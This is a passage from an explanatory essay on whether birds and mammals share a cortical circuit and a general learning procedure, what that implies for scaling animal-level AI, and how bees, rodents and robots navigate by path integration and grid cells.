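Rueda-Alaña and colleagues then used single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity in each cell, to compare 3,123 chick neurons with 3,634 mouse neurons, all of which had formed early in development. Most neurons in the pallium are either excitatory, making other neurons more likely to fire, or inhibitory, making them less likely to fire. The three stations of the canonical circuit consist of excitatory neurons, and inhibitory neurons regulate them.

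When the researchers pooled cells from chicks and mice and used a program to group similar ones, the excitatory neurons fell into six groups. In four of these, more than 85% of the cells came from one species. None of the four inhibitory groups was that one-sided. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have kept similar inhibitory neurons for 320 million years while their excitatory neurons diverged.

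Inhibitory neurons are also distributed differently in birds and mammals. Those that contain the protein parvalbumin occur in every layer of the mammalian cortex, but in the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) they occur almost only in the areas that receive signals from the thalamus.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded from these results that the circuits probably evolved separately. Their argument depends on the assumption that circuits with a common origin should still develop similarly. They defend this assumption by citing the cerebellum, whose circuits form in much the same order in birds, reptiles and mammals. But evolution could have preserved a useful circuit while changing how embryos build it, and the researchers acknowledge that their methods cannot definitively rule this out.

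They add that nobody has found such circuits in amphibians. This gives only limited support to the idea that birds and mammals evolved the circuit separately, because it could have evolved once, after the ancestors of amphibians split off but before the bird and mammal lineages separated.

### Cells that grow alike

Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared cells from the whole chicken pallium with cells from mice, lizards and turtles. Their 2024 preprint reports sequencing 91,829 cells from adult chickens and 142,429 from embryos at eight stages of development. They found that most inhibitory neurons match across species. Excitatory neurons in the hippocampus also match well, so this part of the pallium probably comes from the common ancestor.

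Karten's theory depends most on the DVR neurons that receive signals from the thalamus. If the DVR and cortical circuits have a common origin, these neurons should resemble those in layer 4 of the neocortex. In the chicken, the main type of neuron in these input areas instead resembles cells in the mouse's piriform cortex, which process smell. The input neurons of the hyperpallium do somewhat resemble cells in layers 4 and 5, and Zaremba and colleagues think that these have a common origin with the neocortex. The evidence therefore favours separate origins for the DVR and cortical circuits, but part of the hyperpallium may well share an origin with the neocortex.

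The nidopallium and the hyperpallium also had very similar neurons in adult chickens, although the two regions develop from different zones of the embryo. Several groups of neurons had almost indistinguishable gene activity. The regions were still quite different two days before hatching and had become more alike by adulthood. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the large increase in sights and sounds after hatching completes the change, because neurons in the two regions do similar jobs.

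If two regions of one chicken's brain can grow alike without a common origin, a chicken neuron and a mouse neuron can too, which makes it harder to infer ancestry from adult cells. Neurons with similar gene activity can also do different jobs. Many neurons in the bird mesopallium resemble neurons in the deepest layer of the neocortex that send signals to the thalamus, but mesopallial neurons mostly send signals to other parts of the forebrain.

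### Regulatory DNA

The third study compared the DNA that controls genes. Almost every cell in an animal has the same genes, but each type of cell uses a different selection of them. Enhancers are short stretches of DNA that help turn on particular genes in particular types of cell. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, trained five deep-learning models to recognise enhancers: two on mouse data, two on human data and one on chicken data. Each model predicted which types of brain cell a stretch of DNA was accessible in, which is a sign that those cells may be using it.

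The researchers then tested the models trained only on mammals with chicken DNA, using the 100 stretches most distinctive of each chicken cell type. The models matched non-neuronal cells almost one to one with their mammalian counterparts and distinguished the main groups of inhibitory neurons. They also identified excitatory neurons as excitatory, but often matched one chicken type with several mammalian types. The clearest match was between the mesopallium and the deep layers of the neocortex, a match the other two studies had also found.

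Hecker and colleagues tested one of the models' predictions in living mice. They attached a stretch of DNA from within the gene *FOXP2* to a gene for a fluorescent protein. The stretch is 94.9% identical in mice and chickens, and both versions made cells glow in the mouse striatum, as predicted. This is good evidence that some regulatory DNA still works the same way after 320 million years. But the striatum is part of the basal ganglia, not the pallium, so the experiment does not directly support a common cortical circuit.

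Hecker and colleagues concluded that some of the regulatory programs probably date from the common ancestor, and that birds and mammals later modified them or put them to new uses. The circuits could still have evolved separately, since two lineages can evolve different circuits using the same inherited regulatory programs.

The three studies did not end the dispute. Maria Tosches, who studies brain evolution at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right. Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the results fitted Karten's ideas better, and García-Moreno said both men were right. They had all seen the same results, so much of the remaining disagreement is about whether development or wiring should count for more.

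### Pigeons, turtles and geckos in 2026

The three-station diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is. Lu, Zhang and colleagues studied the connection between two stages of the pigeon's visual system in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* (October 2026). The entopallium handles simple features such as colour and orientation, and the part of the mesopallium above it helps the bird recognise objects and learn categories. The researchers injected a virus that spreads from each neuron to the neurons it sends signals to. Injections into the entopallium labelled many neurons in the mesopallium, but injections into the mesopallium labelled few in the entopallium. Stacho and colleagues had shown that the connection runs both ways, and the new result suggests that it is stronger from the entopallium to the mesopallium.

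Mammals have abundant feedback from later to earlier visual areas, so sparse feedback in birds could be an important difference. But Lu and colleagues used only three pigeons for each injection site, and the number of labelled neurons doesn't measure how much influence the feedback has. They also estimated from gene activity that signalling towards the mesopallium was 2.12 times as strong as signalling back. That estimate adds little evidence because it came from chicks and used 1,620 cells from the entopallium but only 75 from the mesopallium.

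They also recorded from 40 neurons in the two areas. Each neuron responded to a small patch of the bird's view. The patches were about the same size in both areas but more elongated in the mesopallium, which suggests that the mesopallium transforms the signals it receives. No one knows how it does this or whether the visual cortex does the same.

Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá, García-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, compared the pallium of a turtle and a gecko. Both have a DVR with a similar organisation, which the researchers take as a sign that the common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals had one too. A similarity between two reptiles is better evidence about the ancestor of reptiles and birds than about the ancestor they share with mammals, which have no DVR. Even if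 that earlier ancestor had a DVR, it may not have contained the three-station circuit.

Anatomists have not settled how many zones the pallium has. Jiménez and colleagues describe one model with four zones, another with six, and a third in which cell types in the bird pallium form a continuous gradient. Any claim that two regions come from the same zone depends partly on which model is right.

### Ancestry, wiring and computation

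The statement that birds and mammals "share a cortical circuit" can mean that they inherited it from the same ancestor, that its neurons connect in the same pattern, or that it does the same computation.

The evidence for common ancestry is good for inhibitory neurons and the hippocampus, and reasonable for the input neurons of the hyperpallium. But for the DVR circuit, which Karten's argument was about, most of the evidence now points to separate origins.

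The evidence best supports a limited similarity in wiring. Birds and mammals both have the three-station circuit, and both arrange it in columns and layers in sensory areas. Their forebrain networks are also similar at the largest scale. The similarity is weakest at the back of the nidopallium, the region that matters most for flexible behaviour.

Premise 2 depends on computation, and none of these studies tested whether the two circuits compute the same thing. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues came closest. They simulated the growth of both circuits, using 4,000 artificial neurons for the mouse and 8,000 for the chick, and added neurons in the order and at the rates estimated from their data. With suitable connection strengths, the two networks developed similar spontaneous activity. But they connected the neurons at random, and the networks neither processed a sensory signal nor learned.

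Separate origins would be compatible with premise 2 and might even support it. A circuit that evolved twice is probably good at something, whereas one inherited from a common ancestor might have persisted only because it was hard to change. The evidence so far suggests that this circuit is good at processing sights, sounds and touch. To show that it also runs a general learning procedure, researchers would have to record from the same stations in both groups while the animals learn, and find that the connections change according to the same rules.

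## Whether one learning procedure explains general intelligence

The idea that one learning procedure produces general intelligence came from research on the mammalian neocortex, and most of the evidence still comes from mammals. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the small modules of the neocortex process information in a "qualitatively similar" way in every region. According to Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, he thought that nothing in the tissue suits one area to movement and another to the senses. On this view, the visual cortex handles vision because it receives signals from the eyes, and understanding one module would explain a great deal about the rest.

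Jeff Hawkins wrote in *On Intelligence* (2004) that Mountcastle had found a "common algorithm" in all cortical regions. Information Philosopher objects that Mountcastle claimed less than this. Premise 2 also depends on a slightly different claim, that all regions learn in the same way. Regions that learn in the same way can end up computing different things, just as an engineer can use one training program to make one neural network that recognises faces and another that translates French.

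Anatomists and modellers disagree about how uniform the neocortex is. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (Granier, Wilmes and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that the same kinds of cells and wiring patterns recur across cortical areas and mammal species. *The atoms of neural computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014) pointed out that after nearly four decades researchers still had not reached a consensus that a canonical circuit exists.

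### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

If cortical areas differ mainly in their inputs, an area that receives a new input should take on a new function. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) tested this in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*. In newborn ferrets, they cut off the auditory part of the thalamus from its normal input. Fibres from the eyes grew into it instead, and the thalamus passed their signals along its usual route to the auditory cortex.

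The researchers later showed the ferrets striped patterns at various angles while imaging the cortex. In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle, and neurons that respond to the same angle are grouped together. The rewired auditory cortex had developed the same arrangement, and its neurons were as selective as those in the visual cortex. In normal ferrets, the auditory cortex did not respond to the stripes.

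But the new map was less orderly. It had 1.1 "pinwheels" per square millimetre, compared with about 4.5 in a normal visual cortex. Pinwheels are points around which the preferred angles fan out like spokes. The rerouted cortex's internal wiring had also changed only partway towards that of the visual cortex. It had about as many patches of connected neurons, but they were larger and less regular. The maps came from four rerouted ferrets and three normal ones.

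An earlier paper, *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found that the auditory cortex of rerouted ferrets had a two-dimensional map of what the animal could see instead of its usual one-dimensional map of sound frequency.

Neurons can respond to stripes without helping the animal to see, so von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested behaviour in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, the researchers rerouted visual input to the auditory pathway in only one half of the brain, then trained the ferrets to go left for a light seen by the normal half and right for a sound. When the researchers showed a light to the rerouted half, the ferrets went left. Mind Hacks concludes that the ferrets experienced the light as something seen. Their choice shows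 only that they treated it more like a light than a sound, but this is good evidence that auditory tissue can support vision. Izraeli and colleagues (2002) ran the converse experiment in hamsters, getting sound to activate visual areas that had lost their normal input.

In their *Frequently Asked Questions* (2014) about their paper, Marcus and colleagues accept these results but doubt that they apply to the whole cortex. All the rerouting was between primary sensory areas, which might share a method of recognising patterns that the frontal areas lack. The rerouted cortex also kept some of its original properties, and the ferrets' vision had defects. The fibres were guided into place partly by chemical cues that visual and auditory areas share, which might not work elsewhere. Marcus and colleagues knew of no published case in which anyone had rerouted vision to the prefrontal cortex.

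The evidence from mammals is therefore weakest for the brain regions used in planning, as is the evidence from birds. In birds, the cortex-like grid covers the sensory areas but not the region for planning.

### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has developed a more detailed version of the single-procedure idea. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), he counts part of a brain as learning from scratch if its output is no better than chance until the animal has learned something. The standard example is an artificial neural network that starts with random connection strengths. Genes still supply a great deal, including the learning rules and the large-scale wiring.

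Byrnes estimates that over 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. This part, the Learning Subsystem, includes the whole cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth, running reflexes and sending the rewards and other signals that guide learning. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, these signals are why people learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts, although the learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure.

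Byrnes extends the shared-algorithm hypothesis to other vertebrates, arguing that a column of human neocortex does a similar calculation to a column in a rat, or to the equivalent group of cells in the pallium of a bird or lizard.

Learning from scratch does not by itself imply a single procedure. Byrnes notes that a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms would still qualify. He also believes that the cortex is roughly uniform, and he uses this as evidence for learning from scratch. If the tissue is much the same everywhere, he argues, experience must explain why one part handles vision and another language. Someone who doubts that the cortex is uniform has no reason to accept this argument.

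Byrnes also points to layers of tiny neurons in the cerebellum, the hippocampus and many areas of the neocortex that seem to combine nearby inputs at random. Genes cannot specify in advance what to do with a random combination, so the neurons that receive it have to learn. Byrnes thinks the wiring is random partly because the adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of these tiny neurons, far too many for a genome of under one gigabyte to wire individually. In fruit flies, a similar layer is wired differently even in genetically identical individuals. This is a good argument that the receiving neurons learn, but they could learn by different rules in different places.

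Asterisk also cites a 2023 study in which Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits a brain with a generic learner and many specialised instincts. But the number of cell types is only a rough guide to the number of procedures, since the same cell types can form different circuits.

Byrnes says he is confident mostly because he has used these assumptions to explain many facts about brains and behaviour without reaching a dead end. That is a fair reason to continue the research, but a flexible theory can also explain many facts once they are known. His theory would be more persuasive if it predicted results that rival theories did not.

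### Enlarging a mouse

The idea that scaling up a mouse-level AI would be enough to reach human level assumes that the mouse and human neocortex run the same learning procedure, and that genes specify this procedure but not what it learns. If both assumptions are true, a team could get from one level to the other mainly by adding artificial neurons and training, perhaps quickly enough to cause the safety problems discussed in *What follows for research priorities*.

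Byrnes thinks the team would also need to give a human-sized cortex suitable connections between its regions, and steering signals that, for example, mark speech as worth attention. He expects the differences in social instincts between rats and people to be hard to understand, but doesn't think an AGI would need them.

People have only about twelve times as many pallial neurons as ravens. But pilot whales, which have more cortical neurons than people, have not built anything comparable to human science. Someone who attributes human intelligence to a larger number of neurons could point to whales' slower signals, lack of hands or different instincts. These explanations are plausible, but they imply that the number of neurons is not enough.

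The inference also causes a problem for the animal-first hypothesis it is meant to support. If size is the main difference between a mouse and a person, a team that finds the procedure has little reason to stop at the size of a mouse. It might build a small version for testing and a large one soon afterwards, or start with the large one. So even if Premise 2 is true, the first system that anyone recognises as an AGI could be far more capable than a small animal.

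### Many computations in one cortex

Marcus and colleagues suggest that the cortex contains many kinds of circuit, each suited to a different computation. Their provisional list of ten computations includes recognising patterns, holding information in working memory, putting events in sequence and binding variables. Variable binding means temporarily attaching a value to a role, as when a listener works out that "dog" is the subject of a sentence. The listener must be able to put "cat" in the same role without learning the grammar again.

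They also cite physical differences between areas of the cortex. Neurons of the main excitatory type have up to 23 times as many spines in the prefrontal cortex as in the primary visual areas; spines are the small bumps where neurons receive signals. Neurons in the frontal cortex are more likely to connect back to each other. About 75% of the inhibitory neurons in the primary visual cortex contain parvalbumin, but a different type is the most common in the prefrontal cortex. Some excitatory connections in the frontal cortex briefly strengthen with use, whereas most in the cortex briefly weaken.

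Byrnes regards such differences as settings of one algorithm, like the learning rate or number of layers in an artificial network. He points out that the cortex changes gradually from regions with three layers to regions with six. If the three-layer and six-layer regions ran unrelated algorithms, the regions in between should not work, just as no useful program lies halfway between one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles.

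This is a good reply to the list of ten computations, because one learning procedure can produce networks that do all ten. It is less convincing about the physical differences, because Byrnes can call any difference a setting of the same algorithm unless he says in advance how large a difference would count as a new one. The anatomical evidence isn't enough to settle this, since a gradual change in layers doesn't rule out an abrupt change in how connections learn.

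Marblestone now attributes the brain's abilities mainly to its reward functions, not its architecture, as summarised in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. This is close to Byrnes's view that much of what makes a species distinctive lies in the Steering Subsystem.

### Innate skill

Many animals can do useful things before they have had much chance to learn, and critics such as Steven Pinker and Tony Zador think that evolution builds a lot of knowledge into the brain. Byrnes agrees, but thinks this knowledge is in the Steering Subsystem. Mice, for instance, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to one that makes them run away.

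The two views make different predictions about newborns. If Byrnes is right, the cortex should contribute nothing useful until it has learned. He cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the human cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains control slowly during the first year and beyond. But human babies are unusually helpless, so a chick that walks and pecks on its first day is a harder test of the theory. Researchers could switch off parts of the pallium in newly hatched chicks and see which skills survive. If a skill disappeared, though, the chick might have begun to learn it in the egg.

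Innate steering also limits what a larger learner can achieve. Songbirds learn to sing by trying to match a remembered song, and their dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes. Asterisk reports that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different signals to different parts of the brain's centre for associative learning. A larger learner with a mouse's rewards might become extremely good only at what mice care about. Its designers would have to add other rewards to make it learn mathematics.

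### Language and culture

Human brains reached roughly their present size long before anyone farmed, wrote or did physics. Those later achievements depended on language and on knowledge accumulated over many generations. A mouse with a brain enlarged to human size but raised alone might therefore be much less impressive than one would expect from its neuron count.

Defenders of enlargement can answer that large enough brains produce language and culture themselves. For example, deaf children in Nicaragua who had not grown up with a grammatical language created one together. But these children had human brains and human social instincts, so their case is not evidence about what size alone would do.

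The objection about culture has less force for machines, which don't have to invent culture because developers can train them on human writing, as they did with language models. An ordinary mouse couldn't use that writing, so the writing cannot replace whatever else separates mice from people. The objection does show that comparing one mouse with one educated adult exaggerates how much of the difference is in the brain.

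### Brains and artificial networks

Engineers train most artificial networks by backpropagation. The program compares the network's output with the desired output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each connection contributed to the error. This calculation requires the strengths of the connections that carried the signal forward. Neurons have no known way to send this information back, and Byrnes writes that exact backpropagation is widely acknowledged to be impossible in the brain. Researchers have proposed many ways neurons might approximate it but have not agreed on one.

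Artificial neurons also differ from real ones. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces artificial networks to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who treated each neuron as a device that is either on or off. Real neurons come in many types and form more complicated networks.

Artificial networks have generally improved with size, and some people take this as evidence that a mouse brain would too. If the two learn differently, this evidence is only suggestive. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano expects AI to keep succeeding even as it diverges from neuroscience, according to The Transmitter (2025). If he is right, premise 2 would be less relevant to forecasts, because knowing how brains grow would be little help in predicting machines that work differently.

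### Two origins or one

Whether birds and mammals evolved intelligence separately affects how hard we should expect it to be to build. If they found similar solutions independently, such solutions are probably not very hard to find. If they inherited intelligence from a common ancestor, it might have evolved only once, by a rare accident.

Human intelligence alone cannot settle this question, because of observer selection. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asked how it evolved would find it in their own ancestry. Crows are better evidence, because humans could still ask the question if crows were unintelligent. AI Impacts, citing a 2012 paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, suggests that comparing primates with distant lineages could reveal a "hard step", an improbable development on the way to intelligence.

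A made-up example shows how much the number of origins matters. Suppose that 20 lineages besides our own could have evolved a high level of intelligence, each with probability *p*. The chance that at least one did is

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰

If intelligence is easy to evolve, with *p* = 0.1, this chance is about 88%. If it is hard, with *p* = 0.0001, the chance is about 0.2%. Finding one other intelligent lineage therefore favours the easy hypothesis by a factor of about 440. But if the crucial development happened once, in an ancestor that we share with crows, we would find it in both lineages however improbable it was. The factor would then be 1, and intelligence in crows would give us no more evidence of how easily intelligence evolves than our own existence does.

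If ravens and people inherited the same learning procedure from a small lizard-like ancestor, that procedure has already scaled up in two lineages. This would be stronger evidence that enlarging a small system works than if the two had evolved their procedures separately. Separate origins would suggest that a good procedure is easy to find, but the two procedures might not be the same.

The evidence on the DVR favours separate origins for the circuit in birds and mammals. The rules by which connections change could be much older, since the common ancestor already had neurons, a pallium and some of the same inhibitory cells. Birds therefore provide evidence only about steps that came after the split, and none about the step from crow-level or ape-level intelligence to language and science, which only our lineage took. Observer selection applies fully to that step, so human-level intelligence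 could be extremely hard to evolve even if mouse-level intelligence is easy.

Unlike evolution, engineers can copy parts of a working brain, but they don't have hundreds of millions of years. Byrnes thinks researchers might understand the brain's learning parts well enough to build an AGI within five years, or might need 100.

### Testing for the same procedure

Güntürkün (2021), in *Avian pallial circuits and cognition*, says that a deeper understanding of bird cognition requires working out what the similar circuits compute. For learning, that means finding a rule for how connections change and checking it in, say, both a monkey and a crow. One candidate is a three-factor rule, which has the form

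Δ*w* = *η* · *x* · *y* · *m*

Here Δ*w* is the change in the strength of a connection, *x* and *y* are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, *m* is a third signal such as dopamine, and *η* is the learning rate. Researchers could fit the rule to recordings from monkeys learning a task, then use it to predict which connections would change in crows learning the same task. They should let only *η* differ between the species, because almost any rule would fit both if it had enough adjustable settings.

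The rule would have to predict the crows' connections better than rival rules do, and it would have to work in the prefrontal cortex and its bird counterpart, the NCL, as well as in sensory areas. The researchers should also interfere with the third signal and check that learning changes as the rule predicts, because otherwise the rule might describe a side effect of learning.

Researchers could start with slices of brain tissue, which are simpler to compare than whole animals. The Transmitter describes how Buonomano and colleagues trained slices with pulses of light until the neurons learned to predict when the next pulse would come. Giving the same training to slices from a mouse's cortex and a chick's dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) would remove differences in bodies, senses and rewards. Evidence for a shared learning rule would require the slices to learn equally well and also make the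 same errors when the researchers change the intervals, because different rules can solve the same timing problem.

A match would support the shared-algorithm hypothesis but not the claim that enlarging a brain that uses the algorithm leads to human-level intelligence. To support that claim, someone would have to run the learning procedure in simulated brains of several sizes, with the same training and rewards, and find that the larger ones learned abilities the smaller ones could not. Nobody can run this experiment yet because the procedure is still unknown.

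## Navigation

Premise 3 of the animal-first argument is that cognitive capacities come in an order, from those of simple animals up to those of people. Navigation is a convenient first test, because bees, pigeons, rats, people and robots all have to do it. It consists of several abilities, and *Animal navigation without mental representation* distinguishes four:

- steering to a cue, such as a tree that the animal can see;
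- path integration, which means keeping track of the way home by adding up one's own movements;
- following remembered views, for example turning left at the big oak;
- using a cognitive map.

According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, most researchers agree that a cognitive map must at least put several locations into one coordinate system, so that the animal can work out a path between any two of them. Migrating birds can have one navigational ability without another. If someone moves a bird off course during its first migration, it keeps flying in the same compass direction, while an experienced bird changes course and heads for its usual destination.

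### The way home as a sum

Suppose a bee leaves its hive, flies 300 metres north and then 400 metres east. To get home in a straight line, it has to go 300 metres south and 400 metres west at the same time. The distance is

√(300² + 400²) = 500 metres

and the bearing, measured clockwise from north, is

180° + arctan(400/300) ≈ 233°

which is roughly south-west. On a winding flight, the bee has to do the same sum over many short steps, each with its own heading and speed.

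In *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain* (2017), Stone, Webb and colleagues proposed a circuit that could keep a running total of the direction and distance a bee has travelled. The circuit is in the central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain. They recorded from single neurons in bees and found that two kinds of signal meet there. Compass neurons track the bee's heading from polarised light in the sky, and speed neurons respond to the movement of the scene across its eyes. Using electron microscopy, they also identified cells that might store the total.

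The model divides headings into eight directions, 45 degrees apart, as *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* explains. In a simplified version, each direction has a memory cell that adds up how far the bee has travelled that way and counts travel in the opposite direction as negative. The flight north adds 300 to the north cell and subtracts 300 from the south cell. It also adds 212 to the north-east cell, because 300 × cos 45° ≈ 212. After both legs, the cells hold these totals:

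| N | NE | E | SE | S | SW | W | NW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 495 | 400 | 71 | −300 | −495 | −400 | −71 |

The totals form a wave with a height of 500. Its peak is at 53 degrees and its lowest point is at 233 degrees, the direction of home. Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, so a real circuit would have to store the totals as differences from a baseline. The bee compares its current heading with the home direction and turns until they match. PBS's *Bee-Brained Robot Reveals Nature's Navigation Secrets* reports that the researchers also ran the model on a robot, which took a random route and then found the direct path back.

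Path integration becomes less accurate on longer journeys because small errors add up. A compass error of 5 degrees on a 500-metre flight home would put a bee about 44 metres from its hive. Bees and ants therefore rely more on remembered views as they get close to home.

### Place cells and grid cells

Rodents keep track of their position with place cells and grid cells. Each place cell, in the hippocampus, fires when the animal is in one or a few spots. Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many points, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains that grid cells come in a handful of groups called modules. Cells in the same module have the same pattern, shifted by different amounts, and the spacing between firing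 points differs from module to module.

A made-up example with a straight track shows why this is useful. If the track has 60 positions and each place cell fires at only one, the rat needs 60 cells. Three modules with 3, 4 and 5 cells, whose activity repeats every 3, 4 and 5 positions, can distinguish all 60 positions with only 12 cells, because their combined activity repeats only after 3 × 4 × 5 steps. Path integration is also simple, because each step forward shifts the activity in each module by one cell, wherever the rat is on the track.

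The best evidence that rodents use grid cells for path integration comes from an experiment in mice that Dorrell and Whittington describe. Researchers removed one type of receptor from the region around the grid cells, which disrupted the grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration. According to Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, experiments suggest that place cells tie the grid to landmarks, which corrects the error that accumulates during path integration.

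Grid cells and the insect compass have a similar design. In both, some neurons combine the animal's current position or heading with its movement and shift the activity to the next cell. Flies have this circuit but no pallium, so an animal doesn't need anything like a cortex to update its position.

### Whether bees have a map

Biologists widely accept that bees path-integrate, but they have argued for decades about whether bees also have a map. The traditional evidence for a map is that an animal takes a new shortcut. *Navigating space and the developing mind* argues that this evidence was never sufficient, even in the rat experiments that made the idea famous. For example, the bee's 500-metre flight home is a shortcut it has never flown before, but it needs only to add up the distances and directions of its outward flight to find the way, which doesn't require a map.

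A shortcut between two feeding sites is not decisive evidence of a map either. Suppose the same bee knows a second feeder, 300 metres north of the hive. If it remembers the vector from the hive to each feeder, it can subtract one from the other and fly 400 metres west from one feeder to the other, along a line it has never travelled. Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019), in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, showed that small, hypothetical additions to the circuit of Stone and colleagues would produce such shortcuts. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees keep several vectors in long-term memory and can recall them at a familiar place. Some researchers would call a collection of stored vectors a simple map, so part of the dispute is about the word "map".

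*The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes experiments in which the biologist Randolf Menzel and colleagues trained bees to visit a feeder several hundred metres from the hive, caught them as they were leaving for home, and released them elsewhere in the area they had explored. Radar showed that each bee first flew the direction and distance that would have taken it home from the feeder, then searched for a while. Finally it flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive, though it could see neither when it set off.

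Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, showed with an artificial neural network that path integration and a set of separate landmark memories could account for much of this kind of behaviour. On this type of theory, the bee recognises a few landmarks, recalls the direction home that it associates with each, and flies in the average of those directions. The directions are stored relative to the sun, so a bee that is wrong about the time of day should misjudge its direction from the sun and fly the wrong way.

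In *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*, Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014) tested whether bees use a cognitive map by anaesthetising them for six hours, which delays their internal clocks. In an area with almost no visible skyline, the anaesthetised bees first flew about 62 degrees to one side of the direction that normal bees took. But once they had discovered the mistake, they got home about as often as normal bees (19 of 24, against 11 of 13) and about as fast.

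A statistical comparison favoured no effect of the clock shift by 3.5 to 1 over an effect of any size, up to a disastrous one. It favoured no effect by only 1.05 to 1 over a drop of at most 20% in the return rate, so the experiment could not rule out a modest effect. But the results count strongly against the theory of sun-based vectors, which predicts a large effect.

The anaesthetised honeybees' flights home count less strongly in favour of a map. In *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, Cheung et al. (2014) replied that insects can also get home by moving so that what they see better matches a remembered view, which requires neither the sun nor a map. They reconstructed the skyline at the site, blurred it to a bee's eyesight, and found that the best match between the view at the release point and a view remembered from the feeder lay close to the direction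 of the hive. They also suggested that the anaesthetic had erased the bees' home vector (their stored direction and distance to the hive) instead of shifting their clocks, since at least 8 of the 24 bees first flew towards the feeder.

The reconstruction covered only the release points of a second experiment, where a line of bushes was visible. In the first experiment, the bees would have had to rely mainly on patterns on the ground. In *Reply to Cheung et al*, Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014) maintained that a map was still the best interpretation. Fred Dyer, who signed the letter by Cheung and colleagues, told Scientific American that the experiment was good evidence against sun-based vector addition but had not convinced him that bees have a map.

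Bees combine vectors with remembered views, and this may be enough to explain all their navigation. A better test would release a bee where matching views would send it the wrong way, and record what it can see from there, including the ground. If the bee still flew home, the case for a map would be much stronger.

### Artificial grid cells

Machines now have all four abilities, though they usually use different methods than animals do and often need more resources. For path integration, researchers can compare the methods cell by cell.

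Banino and colleagues trained an artificial network to track its position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide. The network received only its own speed and turning as input, and the researchers trained it to match the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. After 15 seconds of movement, its average error was 16 centimetres, compared with 91 for an untrained network. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units developed firing patterns like those of grid cells.

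They then built this network into an agent and trained it by trial and error in simulated mazes. It reached goals more often than a human expert and took shortcuts through doors that had just opened. Silencing the most grid-like units harmed its performance more than silencing other units, which is good evidence that the agent was using the grid-like ones. Training took about 200 million steps, but the trained agent needed to find a goal only once before it could return there directly.

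A machine trained on an animal's task might not develop the animal's method. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued that learning path integration does not by itself produce grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed anything like grid cells. Whether they did depended mainly on how the experimenters had encoded position in the training signal. Networks trained to output plain coordinates learned path integration without grid cells, and where grids did appear, the experimenters' settings determined their spacing.

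Dorrell and Whittington list four published rebuttals in one part of this dispute. They conclude that a model can reproduce most features of real grid cells if it has to path-integrate, encode position precisely, and respect biological limits such as low neural activity. Grid cells may therefore be a good solution specifically for brains, and engineers have little reason to expect them in a system built without a brain's limits.

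### A drone that flies home like a bee

Most robots navigate by building a detailed three-dimensional map, which lets them plan the best path to any place on it. These robots have the fourth ability in a fuller form than anyone has demonstrated in a bee. But these maps take up hundreds of megabytes even for modest environments, and the robot needs something like a high-end laptop to use them.

*Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars et al., 2026) describes Bee-Nav, a system that needs far fewer computing resources. Young honeybees make one or more short flights around the hive before they go foraging. The drone does the same around its own home, using path integration to keep track of the way back. The pictures it takes and the home vectors it calculates train a small neural network to estimate the direction and distance of home from a single picture.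 The drone can then fly far away, return by path integration, and use the network near home to correct the accumulated error.

The networks occupied only 3.4 or 42 kilobytes and ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. The drone came within half a metre of home on every flight of 30 to 110 metres and on 70% of flights of 200 to 600 metres in windy conditions. These success rates are rough because they are based on four or five full flights in each environment. At the largest site, the researchers had to put objects on the ground as landmarks. They did most of the training on a laptop, although training on board the drone also worked in a small arena.

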